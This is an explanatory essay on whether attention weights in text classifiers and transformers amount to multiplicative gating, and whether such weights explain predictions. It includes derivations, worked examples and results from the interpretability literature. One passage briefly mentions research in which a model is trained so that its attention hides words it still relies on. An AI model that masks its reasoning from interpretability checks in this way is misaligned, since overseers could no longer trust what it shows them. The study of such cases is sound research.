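# Whether attention in transformers can be read as multiplicative gating

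## Gates, attention weights and how they differ

Attention mixes information from several places in a neural network's input. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), the network computes a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the token's content by that weight, and adds up the results. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use attention in successive layers. Gating is similar. A gate is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes from its input and multiplies by another signal to control how much of that signal gets through.

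This similarity raises the question of whether attention is simply gating under another name. The answer matters in practice because people often read attention weights as a record of which words mattered to a network's output. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that in one class of text classifiers the weights are gate values and cannot be read that way. Judging such arguments requires knowing what gates and attention layers compute and how the two computations differ.

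### Gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. It is a recurrent network, which means it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. Earlier recurrent networks were hard to train on long sequences because the error signal used for learning tended to fade as it passed back through many steps. The LSTM addresses this with a memory cell that has gates around it. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) defines a gate as a sigmoid unit whose value multiplies the value of another node. The sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate value of zero cuts off the flow from the other node, and a value of one lets all of it through.

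A modern LSTM has an input gate i, a forget gate f and an output gate o. Each gate applies its own learned weights to the current input xₜ and the network's previous output hₜ₋₁, and passes the result through the sigmoid. The candidate content g, which the cell may or may not store, comes from the same two vectors. The cell's state s and output h are then

sₜ = iₜ ⊙ gₜ + fₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(sₜ)

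where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the stored content stays as it is for any number of steps. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, illustrate this with an LSTM of a single unit, trained to store a number at one cue and report it at another. After training, the first cue opened the input gate and closed the forget gate, which overwrote the old memory, and the second cue opened the output gate.

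Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, carried gating over to a network without recurrence, in which each layer computes its output from a fixed window of words. Their gated linear unit is

h(X) = (X∗W + b) ⊙ σ(X∗V + c)

Here X is the layer's input, ∗ is a convolution, which applies the same learned weights to each window in turn, and the other letters are learned parameters. The bracket on the left is the signal and the sigmoid is the gate. Vashishth and colleagues write the unit more generally as h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)), where the signal and the gate are two functions of the same input.

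Dauphin and colleagues also tested which part of the gated linear unit improves its performance. On a large benchmark of news sentences, a network of purely linear layers reached a perplexity of 115. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.) A network that multiplied two linear functions of the input, with no sigmoid, reached 61, and the gated linear unit lowered that by roughly another 20 points. So most of the gain came from the multiplication, and a smaller part came from restricting the multiplier to a gate's range of 0 to 1.

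The ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is equivalent to multiplying the input by 1 where it is positive and by 0 where it is not. If this counts as gating, gates appear almost everywhere in neural networks. Calling attention a gate is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which properties of gates it shares.

### Attention

Attention came out of machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, from which a second network, the decoder, produced the translation word by word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a vector hⱼ for every source word and gave the decoder a fresh weighted sum of these vectors before each output word. A small feed-forward network first scores each source word against the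 decoder's current state s:

eⱼ = vᵀ tanh(Ws + Uhⱼ)

The number eⱼ is the attention score. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the attention weights αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ). The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ. This is called additive attention because the score comes from adding a transformed s to a transformed hⱼ. In models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

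A classifier that reads a single text has no decoder to supply s. The classifiers that Vashishth and colleagues analyse instead score each token as cᵀ tanh(Whⱼ + b), where c is a learned vector shared across all inputs. The softmax and the weighted sum are unchanged.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer on a score that is faster to compute. Learned matrices turn tokens into three kinds of vector. The query belongs to the token whose output the layer is computing. The layer compares it with the key of each token available to it, and the resulting weight multiplies that token's value, which is the content passed on. For all tokens at once,

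Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) V

where dₖ is the number of coordinates in a key. The division keeps scores from growing with the size of the vectors. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where it has almost no gradient left to learn from.

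A transformer layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The original transformer, a translation model, takes its cross-attention queries from the translation so far and the keys and values from the source sentence. When a model must not use later words, it sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly 0, because the softmax turns any finite score into a positive weight.

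*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), like much of the literature, uses the term "multiplicative attention" for scores computed by multiplying two vectors together, as in the transformer. The comparison with gating is about a later multiplication, when the weight multiplies the content. Additive attention includes this later step too.

### A small head worked by hand

Suppose an attention head draws on three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 and one-dimensional values 0, 2 and −1. Attention exponentiates the scores to get 7.389, 2.718 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.107, to get the weights. LSTM-style gating would instead apply a separate sigmoid to each score.

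| Token | Score | Value | Softmax weight | Weight × value | Sigmoid gate | Gate × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.489 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| Sum | | | 1 | **0.399** | 2.112 | **0.962** |

Both heads rank the tokens in the same order, but they respond differently when all the scores shift by the same amount. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, so the output is still 0.399. The same shift lowers the sigmoid gates to 0.047, 0.018 and 0.007, which reduces the output almost to zero, at 0.029.

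Suppose we restore the original scores and raise only the first, from 2 to 3. That token's value is 0, so it adds nothing to either sum. The sigmoid output therefore stays at 0.962, but the softmax output falls by more than half, from 0.399 to 0.186, because the token's larger weight leaves less for the other two.

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, studied full transformers with sigmoids in place of the softmax. Before applying the sigmoid, they added a constant to every score, usually −ln n for a sequence of n tokens. In the three-token head, adding −ln 3 lowers the gates to 0.711, 0.475 and 0.250, and the output to 0.701.

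### Four features for comparison

Gates and attention weights differ in what they multiply, where they come from, whether raising one lowers the others, and how finely they divide the signal.

| Mechanism | Signal | Source of the multiplier | Multipliers | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM forget gate | stored state | current input and previous output | independent | one per coordinate |
| Gated linear unit | linear function of the input | the same input | independent | one per coordinate |
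| Additive attention, one text | token vectors | the same text | compete | one per token |
| Additive attention, translation | source-word vectors | source words and decoder state | compete | one per token |
| Self-attention | values | queries and keys from the same sequence | compete | one per token in each head |
| Cross-attention | values | queries from another sequence, keys from the same one | compete | one per token in each head |
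| Sigmoid self-attention | values | queries and keys from the same sequence | independent | one per token in each head |

Gated linear units, LSTMs and attention all multiply a signal, so multiplication alone doesn't settle whether attention weights are gates. A gated linear unit keeps a separate product for each position, whereas attention adds the products across tokens. But this addition doesn't rule out calling attention weights gates, because an LSTM also adds two gated terms to compute its new cell state.

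There is more disagreement about where the multiplier should come from. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) writes a gate as Y ⊙ σ(XW), where Y is the signal and X is the input that sets the gate. In a gated linear unit, Y is also computed from X. In an LSTM's forget gate, the signal is the old state, and the current input helps determine how much of it is kept. Ordinary usage therefore already allows a gate to depend on something other than the signal. A definition based on the gated linear unit is narrower and excludes some attention layers that count as gates under the looser one.

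Yang and Wang identify competition as the critical difference between attention and gating. They write that attention is normalized and so often has a single focus, while a network can open or close all of its gates together. In the three-token head, lowering every score by 5 left the attention weights unchanged because they are normalized. Yang and Wang still see a connection between the two, and in the same primer they list attention as one way the brain gates sensory signals.

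A little algebra shows how narrow the difference is. Write R for the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores. Then

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(eⱼ) + R) = σ(eⱼ − ln R)

Each attention weight is exactly a sigmoid gate on its own score. It differs from an ordinary gate because its threshold, ln R, rises and falls with the scores of the other tokens, where R is the sum of the exponentials of those scores. For the second token in the worked example, which has a score of 1, R is 7.389 + 1, so the threshold is 2.127 and the attention weight is σ(1 − 2.127) = 0.245.

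Some gates also involve competition. The translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues contained gates as well as attention, and its update gate z mixed old and new content as (1 − z) ⊙ old + z ⊙ new. The two multipliers sum to 1 in every coordinate, so increasing the weight on the new content reduces the weight on the old. Like attention weights, they are normalized, though across two candidates rather than all the words of a sentence.

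In two sets of experiments, models without competition between attention weights did as well as softmax models or better. Ramapuram and colleagues trained sigmoid and softmax versions of models for images, speech and language, and the sigmoid versions matched the softmax ones. *Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison in models that read the genes active in a cell. Several regulators may act on one gene at full strength, so weights that must sum to a fixed total are a poor fit. The sigmoid models had lower validation loss on all six held-out datasets. In a deliberately harsh test with 8,000-token sequences and no gradient clipping, softmax training broke down but sigmoid training did not. *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) proves that sigmoid attention needs less data to reach the same approximation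 error when each row of attention is modelled as a mixture of experts.

These results make it hard to argue that attention works because its weights compete. They don't show that a trained softmax head is a set of independent gates, because the sigmoid models learned their parameters from scratch. The constant −ln n also partly restores normalization. When all scores are zero, it sets each gate to 1/(n + 1), so the gates sum to nearly 1. Ramapuram and colleagues also found that their sigmoid language models did worse than softmax ones when nothing limited the size of the attention output early in training.

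The last feature, grain, appears only when a head's values have more than one coordinate. A gated linear unit can let through the third coordinate of a vector and block the fourth. An attention weight multiplies a token's whole value vector by one number, so it cannot pick out part of the token's content. Using multiple heads partly removes this limit. The original transformer had eight heads with 64 coordinates each, which gives every pair of tokens eight multipliers, one for each block of 64. Designers can also add an ordinary gate after the attention step for finer control. For example, the model in *Motif 3* (2026) computes a separate sigmoid value for every coordinate of its heads' outputs.

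## The 2019 proof for classifiers that read one text

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a network's output. Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, had tested text classifiers and found the weights a poor guide to what drove the predictions. Other groups had found that attention in transformers follows grammatical structure. Vashishth and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings. Their Proposition 4.1 states that the attention layer of a classifier that reads a single text "can be interpreted as a gating unit", and they used it to account for the weights' failure to explain predictions in text classification. Following Jain and Wallace, they took the weights to explain an output if the inputs with high weights are responsible for it.

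### The classifier and the proof

The classifier first looks up each word's vector in GloVe, a published table of word vectors. A bidirectional recurrent network then reads the text forwards and backwards and produces a state hᵢ for each token, which reflects both the word and its surroundings. The attention layer gives each state the score eᵢ = cᵀ tanh(Whᵢ + b), and a softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ. The weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ goes to a final linear layer, and a second softmax turns the result into a probability for each label.

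The vector c acts as a query, but after training it is the same for every text. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, call this unintuitive because different texts would seem to require different information, but they found that fixed and varying queries worked equally well. The proof requires c to be constant so that nothing from outside the text enters the score.

Vashishth and colleagues start from the general form of a gate, h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)), and make three substitutions:

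1. f(X) = X, so the signal is the input itself.
2. g(X) = cᵀ tanh(WX + b), so the quantity that sets the gate is the attention score.
3. The softmax takes the place of the sigmoid σ.

The result is X ⊙ softmax(cᵀ tanh(WX + b)), in which each token's vector is multiplied by its attention weight. The proof covers recurrent classifiers with additive attention on top, not transformers. It includes a hierarchical version that applies the same formula first to words and then to sentences. Vashishth and colleagues say the reduction fails for self-attention and when the score also depends on a second text.

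### Testing the substitutions

X, described in the proof as "the input", has to be the table of encoder states, with one row per token, because the attention layer never receives the words or their GloVe vectors. This correction doesn't change the algebra, but it changes what a weight refers to. A large αᵢ is a large weight on a state that already contains information from the rest of the text, so it isn't straightforwardly a weight on word i.

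The first substitution is harmless. In the gated linear unit of Dauphin and colleagues, f is a linear function of the input, and the identity is a simple case of one. The fit becomes closer still if we bring in the classifier's last layer. Take a classifier with two labels, whose final layer computes a single number, the logit, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. Because the attention weights sum to 1, Tutek and Šnajder can move that layer inside the sum:

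w·(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + β = Σᵢ αᵢ(w·hᵢ + β)

Here w and β are the final layer's parameters. Each bracket on the right is the logit the classifier would give if all the attention fell on that token. The signal is now a linear function of the state, as in a gated linear unit, and the attention weight multiplies it.

The same rearrangement mostly resolves the concern that attention gives each token a single weight, rather than one per coordinate. The proof's product requires copying that weight across all the coordinates of hᵢ. This is a real restriction in general, but a two-label classifier ultimately uses only one number from each token, so one multiplier is enough. With more labels, a single weight has to multiply several logits at once, and the restriction matters again. How much it matters in practice probably depends on the surrounding layers. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer*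 (2026), which adds a gated correction step to a different kind of attention layer, reports that a single scalar gate was about as accurate as one gate per dimension, since the separate projections nearby could compensate for the lack of per-dimension gates.

The second substitution also causes no problem. Dauphin and colleagues set their gates with a linear function, while the attention score has an extra tanh layer, but the general form allows g to be any function of X.

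The proof is weakest at the third substitution. Raising one softmax weight lowers the others, whereas sigmoid gates can vary independently, yet Vashishth and colleagues replace one with the other without arguing that the result is still a gate. *A Boltzmann-machine-enhanced Transformer For DNA Sequence Classification* (2026) distinguishes softmax attention, which it describes as "weight allocation", from gating, for which it introduces separate on/off variables.

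The identity from the previous section, αᵢ = σ(eᵢ − ln Rᵢ), fixes this step. Here Rᵢ is the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' scores. Since Rᵢ depends only on the text, we can keep the sigmoid and define the i-th entry of g as eᵢ − ln Rᵢ. The product in the proof then fits the general form exactly. The gate on one word depends on other words, as it does in the gates of Dauphin and colleagues, where each convolution covers a window of several words. The remaining difference is that attention's gates must sum to 1.

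Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) proved in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* that this constraint affects what a simplified one-text classifier can do. Their model scores each token against a learned constant vector, without the tanh layer, and has to detect a weak signal. In negative examples every token is random noise, and in positive examples a fixed pattern of strength θ is added to a few tokens at unpredictable positions. As the number of tokens L grows, the errors of softmax attention with the best parameters vanish if θ stays above √(2 ln L) by some fixed factor. If a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1 replaces the softmax and acts on each score separately, the errors vanish only if θ grows faster than √L. When θ grows more slowly than √L, such a model does no better than always guessing the more common label. At L = 10,000, √(2 ln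 L) is about 4.3 and √L is 100.

The separate gates in this comparison do badly, however, because they have no adjustable threshold. Noise scores are centred on zero, where the gate is already partly open, so about half of the noise tokens get through and together outweigh the signal. When the scoring vector has length 1, the largest of L noise scores is around √(2 ln L). A steep enough gate with a threshold slightly above that would shut out the noise and admit the signal. The softmax supplies a threshold, ln Rᵢ, that adjusts to the text. The result of Barnfield and colleagues is therefore evidence against treating the softmax and a plain sigmoid as interchangeable, but not against the repaired proof.

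Finally, the classifier adds its gated vectors together, but the formula f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)) has no sum in it, and the proof leaves this difference out. Strictly, then, the proposition describes only the multiplication inside the attention layer. We can easily add a summing step after the gate, but because attention weights sum to 1, the output is an average and can't leave the range of the values averaged. Ordinary gates don't have this limit. If three tokens have logits of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, attention must produce a logit between 1.1 and 1.3, while the sum from three independent gates could be anything from 0 to 3.6.

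A careful version of Proposition 4.1 is true. In these classifiers, attention multiplies each token's state by a sigmoid gate computed from the same text, with the gates constrained to sum to 1, and then adds up the results. The identity function, the tanh layer and the copying of one number across coordinates are mostly matters of notation here, but the constraint and the sum together give attention less control over the output than free gates would have.

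### From "gate" to "not an explanation"

Vashishth and colleagues then argue that the weights in single-text tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and therefore don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. This conclusion has been influential, and Bibal, Cardon and colleagues repeat it in their 2022 survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, without examining whether the second claim follows from the first.

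The first half seems inconsistent with how the paper uses the word "attention". Its opening sentence describes attention as a way to get a weighted sum of a layer's vectors, and the classifier's weights do produce such a sum. Showing that something is a gate proves it isn't attention only if nothing can be both a gate and attention.

The second half needs a premise that the proposition doesn't provide, that gate values don't show which inputs are responsible for an output. This is doubtful as a general claim about gates. Dauphin and colleagues, whose gate the proof borrows, write that gating lets their model "select which words or features are relevant" for predicting the next word. If a gate does that, its value is at least some evidence about what the network used. Researchers who call attention a gate also don't always mean it as a criticism. *Sea-Net* (2026), a time-series classifier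 designed to be interpretable, uses the word "gate" for a tanh layer that computes attention weights.

In one case, training also provably gives the weights the right kind of selectivity. Barnfield and colleagues analysed their softmax classifier after two steps of gradient descent. As the number of training examples per dimension grows, the scoring vector aligns more closely with the hidden pattern, and the tokens that carry the pattern, which determine the label by construction, get larger weights. The alignment can also be reversed, so that the uninformative tokens get the larger weights. The direction depends on factors such as the learning rates and the share of positive examples.

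Vashishth and colleagues support their reading with an example from a set of film reviews: "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The tokens "great", "too" and "bad" get the highest weights. They take this as a sign of gating, because the layer gives high weights to words relevant to positive and negative sentiment, whatever the model predicts.

But a classifier that weighs evidence on both sides should do this. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) distinguish each token's attention score from its polarity score, which measures which label the token supports and how strongly. The output is the sum of the polarity scores, each multiplied by the token's attention weight. The following invented numbers show how the review could work.

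| Token | Attention weight | Polarity score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.40 | +3.0 | +1.20 |
| too | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 |
| bad | 0.30 | −2.5 | −0.75 |
| the other 11 words | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | | **+0.30** |

Suppose we remove a word, keep the other scores and recompute the weights. Without "great" the output falls from +0.30 to −1.50, and without "bad" it rises to +1.50. Removing one of the eleven neutral words hardly changes it. In this example the weights correctly pick out the words on which the output depends, but they can't show whether a word raises or lowers the output, because they are never negative. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives a similar case from a one-layer transformer-style classifier. Attention marked "questionable" as important in a film review, but only methods that can assign negative values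 identified it as counting against the film.

"Too bad" is a complaint about home video and has nothing to do with the quality of the film, so it is a poor basis for the prediction. But a model can rely on a word for a bad reason, so this doesn't show that the weights misrepresent what the classifier did. In the literature on explanation, an account is *faithful* if it matches how the model works and *plausible* if it makes sense to people. The weights were fairly plausible. Annotators working for Vashishth and colleagues looked at 100 film reviews with their original weights and judged the three top-weighted words relevant to the prediction in 84% of them. Neither the example nor the annotators' judgement can show whether the weights were faithful.

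Sun and Lu's analysis of training suggests that which words get high attention scores may depend on fairly ordinary settings. In a simple model that attends directly to word vectors, they found that words tied to either label tend to acquire high scores while neutral words don't, as in the review. But this depends on the constant that divides the scores. If it is too large, positive and negative words tend to end up with scores of opposite sign, and the weights then favour the vocabulary of one label, though the layer still has the form of a gate.

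The most promising alternative premise for the inference is that a gate value shows how much of a signal gets through, but not what the signal is or what later layers do with it. Lopardo and colleagues point out that if the last layer maps a token's value to zero, the token makes no direct contribution, however large its attention weight. This is a good reason not to read weights by themselves, but it applies to every attention layer, including those in translation and two-text tasks, where Vashishth and colleagues hold that the weights do reflect the model's reasoning. A premise strong enough to support their conclusion about single texts would therefore undermine their conclusion about these other tasks.

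Their case also rests on an experiment in which they altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that accuracy fell only slightly. But gating need not be the reason the weights make little difference. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, attribute this to the recurrent encoder. They measured how closely its states point in the same direction, using the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states in a text. The figure was 0.69 for film reviews, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. When the states are that similar, changing the weights has little effect on their weighted average, for the same reason that the three logits above could yield only a narrow range of outputs.

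Mohankumar and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty on similar states, without changing the attention formula. The similarity fell to 0.08, and accuracy on the film reviews fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. For each version, they trained a second network to extract a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. These words received 47% of the attention in the original classifier and 76% in the modified one, even though its extracted sets were shorter. Tutek and Šnajder used a related method, keeping each state close to its own word's vector, which made predictions considerably more sensitive to changes in the attention weights. Proposition 4.1 holds for both the original and the modified classifiers, so it can't explain why the original weights were uninformative.

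## What happens when a text classifier's attention weights are changed

Vashishth and colleagues offered their proof to explain experiments from earlier in 2019, in which researchers altered the attention weights of text classifiers and found that the predictions often barely changed. If a network gives the same answer whichever words it attends to, its weights seem to be a poor explanation of that answer. Whether this conclusion follows, and whether gating is relevant, depends on the details of the experiments.

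### The case against the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Most of their tests used classifiers of the kind the proof covers.

Jain and Wallace tested the first requirement by comparing the ranking of words by attention weight with two other rankings. One came from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. The other came from leave-one-out, which removes each word in turn and records how the output changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out.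 On posts about baseball and hockey, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. Jain and Wallace concede that a long tail of irrelevant words could depress τ. But the same noise should have affected the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, and these usually agreed with each other much better.

For the second requirement, they kept the encoder's states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling a text's weights 100 times often produced a small median change in the output, even when one word had most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the predicted probability by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the classifier had given a large weight to "waste", but the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction the same.

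One exception was a classifier that predicted diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Shuffling its attention weights changed its output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when they receive little attention weight.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the encoder's states correctly, without asking how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In hierarchical classifiers, whose last attention layer weighs sentences, removing the largest weight changed the label for 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random weight. The largest weight was therefore a better indicator of importance than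 a random one, but removing it left most labels unchanged.

They then removed states one after another until the label changed. Removing states in order of the gradient of the output with respect to each weight generally took fewer removals than going in order of the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did.

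Some algebra suggests why the weights did worse. As the previous section showed, a two-label classifier's output is y = Σᵢ αᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the logit from token i alone. Removing token j and rescaling the other weights changes it by

αⱼ(y − ℓⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

The effect of removing a token depends on its weight αⱼ and on the distance between its own logit ℓⱼ and the output. If that distance is zero, removing the token doesn't change the output, however large its weight. The gradient with respect to αⱼ depends on ℓⱼ, so it contains information that the weight lacks.

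### The reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the finding about gradients but objects to the adversarial weights. A trained part of the network computes the real weights, whereas Jain and Wallace set theirs by hand, separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights give the same result. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) adds that nobody would rely on weights the model never produces.

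Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. They retrained them with equal attention weights on every token and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles. It fell further on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. Arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped AG News and a dataset of newsgroup posts from further tests.

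Next they trained an adversary, a second classifier that had to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. One version for IMDB reached an F1 of 0.905 with weights that differed from the original's by 0.615, on a scale whose maximum is about 0.69. So two trained classifiers can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, which supports Jain and Wallace. But this is harder to achieve than it had seemed from the hand-set weights. For most datasets, a trained adversary matched the original's predictions less closely as its weights moved further from the original's. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method produced such adversaries for classification but not for question answering or for inference between sentences.

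In their last test, they moved the weights into a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. The table gives this network's F1 with weights from four sources. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences from film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
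| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights must mark words that are informative on their own. On IMDB, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights, presumably because the adversary's weights fell on words that carry little information by themselves, at positions where its recurrent encoder had stored useful information. These results don't prove that the original classifier relied on the words it weighted most, but they show that the transplanted weights, which are gate values under Proposition 4.1, contained information about which words matter.

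*Learning to Deceive* describes the more worrying possibility that a model's own attention weights might be misleading. According to the summary of its method in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), training reduces the attention on chosen words while the model demonstrably still uses them.

### Equal and shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues addressed the dispute with a broader set of tests. Their single-text tests used a flat classifier and a hierarchical one on SST, IMDB, AG News and Yelp reviews. The table gives the original accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points after each alteration.

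| Classifier and weights | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, original weights | 83.4 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 66.7 |
| Equal in training and testing | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Equal in testing only | −0.8 | −6.3 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Shuffled in testing only | −1.7 | −5.1 | −0.9 | −7.8 |
| Hierarchical, original weights | 83.2 | 89.7 | 96.1 | 65.8 |
| Equal in training and testing | −1.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
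| Equal in testing only | −1.0 | −6.5 | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Shuffled in testing only | −1.8 | −5.1 | −0.7 | −10.7 |

Training with equal attention weights lowered performance by about 0.5 points on average. Vashishth and colleagues give the average relative loss as 0.1%, but their own table implies about 0.6%. Either figure is far below the losses of around 50% that they report for tasks with two texts and for translation.

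Retraining, however, tests whether the task requires unequal weights. Changing the weights after training tests whether the finished classifier depends on the ones it learned, and this lowered accuracy much more. Shuffling them reduced accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by 10.7 points for the hierarchical Yelp classifier, about a sixth of its accuracy. Vashishth and colleagues describe the effect as small, which is fair for SST and AG News but not for Yelp. Accuracy also doesn't reflect every change, since a prediction may become much less confident without switching labels.

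The annotators who had found the top-weighted words relevant in 84% of IMDB reviews also judged 100 reviews with shuffled weights. They found the top-weighted words relevant in only 12% of these, yet the share of correct predictions fell only from 91% to 84%. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights don't provide a reason for the prediction. But the results show only that the classifier can usually predict correctly without its own weights, which is little evidence of what it used when it had them.

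### Does insensitivity point to a gate?

Small losses are compatible with gating, but gating alone gives no reason to expect them, since scrambling the gates of an LSTM would probably ruin it. Vashishth and colleagues explain the small losses by saying that the gating mechanism helps only slightly, so damaging it does little harm. Their proof doesn't establish that the benefit is slight, so this is an extra assumption.

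Some single-text classifiers are very sensitive to changes in their attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder found that every alteration of the weights reduced F1 to zero on the diabetes task. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 22.4 points on the anemia task and by 13.4 points on IMDB, where Vashishth and colleagues had measured a 5.1-point drop in accuracy. The two IMDB figures come from different metrics and training settings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a standard classifier's sensitivity varies a good deal between set-ups. Proposition 4.1 holds for all of these classifiers, so it can't explain the differences.

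Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder weakened the agreement between attention and gradients, because it can mix information from any word into any state. When they replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, the agreement on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern in their flat classifiers. Removing the largest weight changed the label for 14.6% of IMDB texts with a recurrent encoder, 17.5% with one that sees only neighbouring words, and 27.9% with no encoder. The recurrent encoder also gave the lowest figure on the other two sets of reviews, but the highest on a topic-classification task. Serrano and Smith add that models without an encoder seem more brittle in general, since removing states in random order also changed their decisions sooner.

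The logits ℓᵢ give more direct evidence. In Tutek and Šnajder's standard classifier for AG News, attending to a single token gave an average prediction probability of 0.887, so most states could replace one another. Training each state to stay close to its own word's vector reduced this probability to 0.615. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered the score by 14.6 points rather than 3.9, while F1 with unshuffled weights fell by less than a point. In a preliminary test of the standard encoder on IMDB, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

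Because of this mixing, Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods, such as gradients multiplied by the input, to developers who want to know which input words mattered. These methods typically follow the whole path from word vectors to output, whereas attention weights describe a single point along it. They acknowledge that saliency methods have faults too. For instance, deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change even if the word was unimportant. The same concern applies to shuffled attention weights.

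Insensitivity to the attention weights may also come from the task. A long film review usually contains many words that favour the same verdict, so an average over all of them will tend to give the right verdict. If this is the explanation, a prediction from one arbitrary word should be poor, whereas if the encoder has spread the answer across all the states, almost any one state should be enough.

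Sun and Lu trained classifiers with different values of λ, the constant that divides the attention scores. A tiny λ puts nearly all the weight on one token, and a huge λ makes the weights almost equal. The table gives the classifiers' test accuracies in per cent, where 20News refers to the baseball and hockey posts.

| Input to the attention layer | λ | SST | IMDB | 20News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
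| Word vectors | 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| Word vectors | 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| Word vectors | 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| LSTM states | 0.001 | 79.8 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
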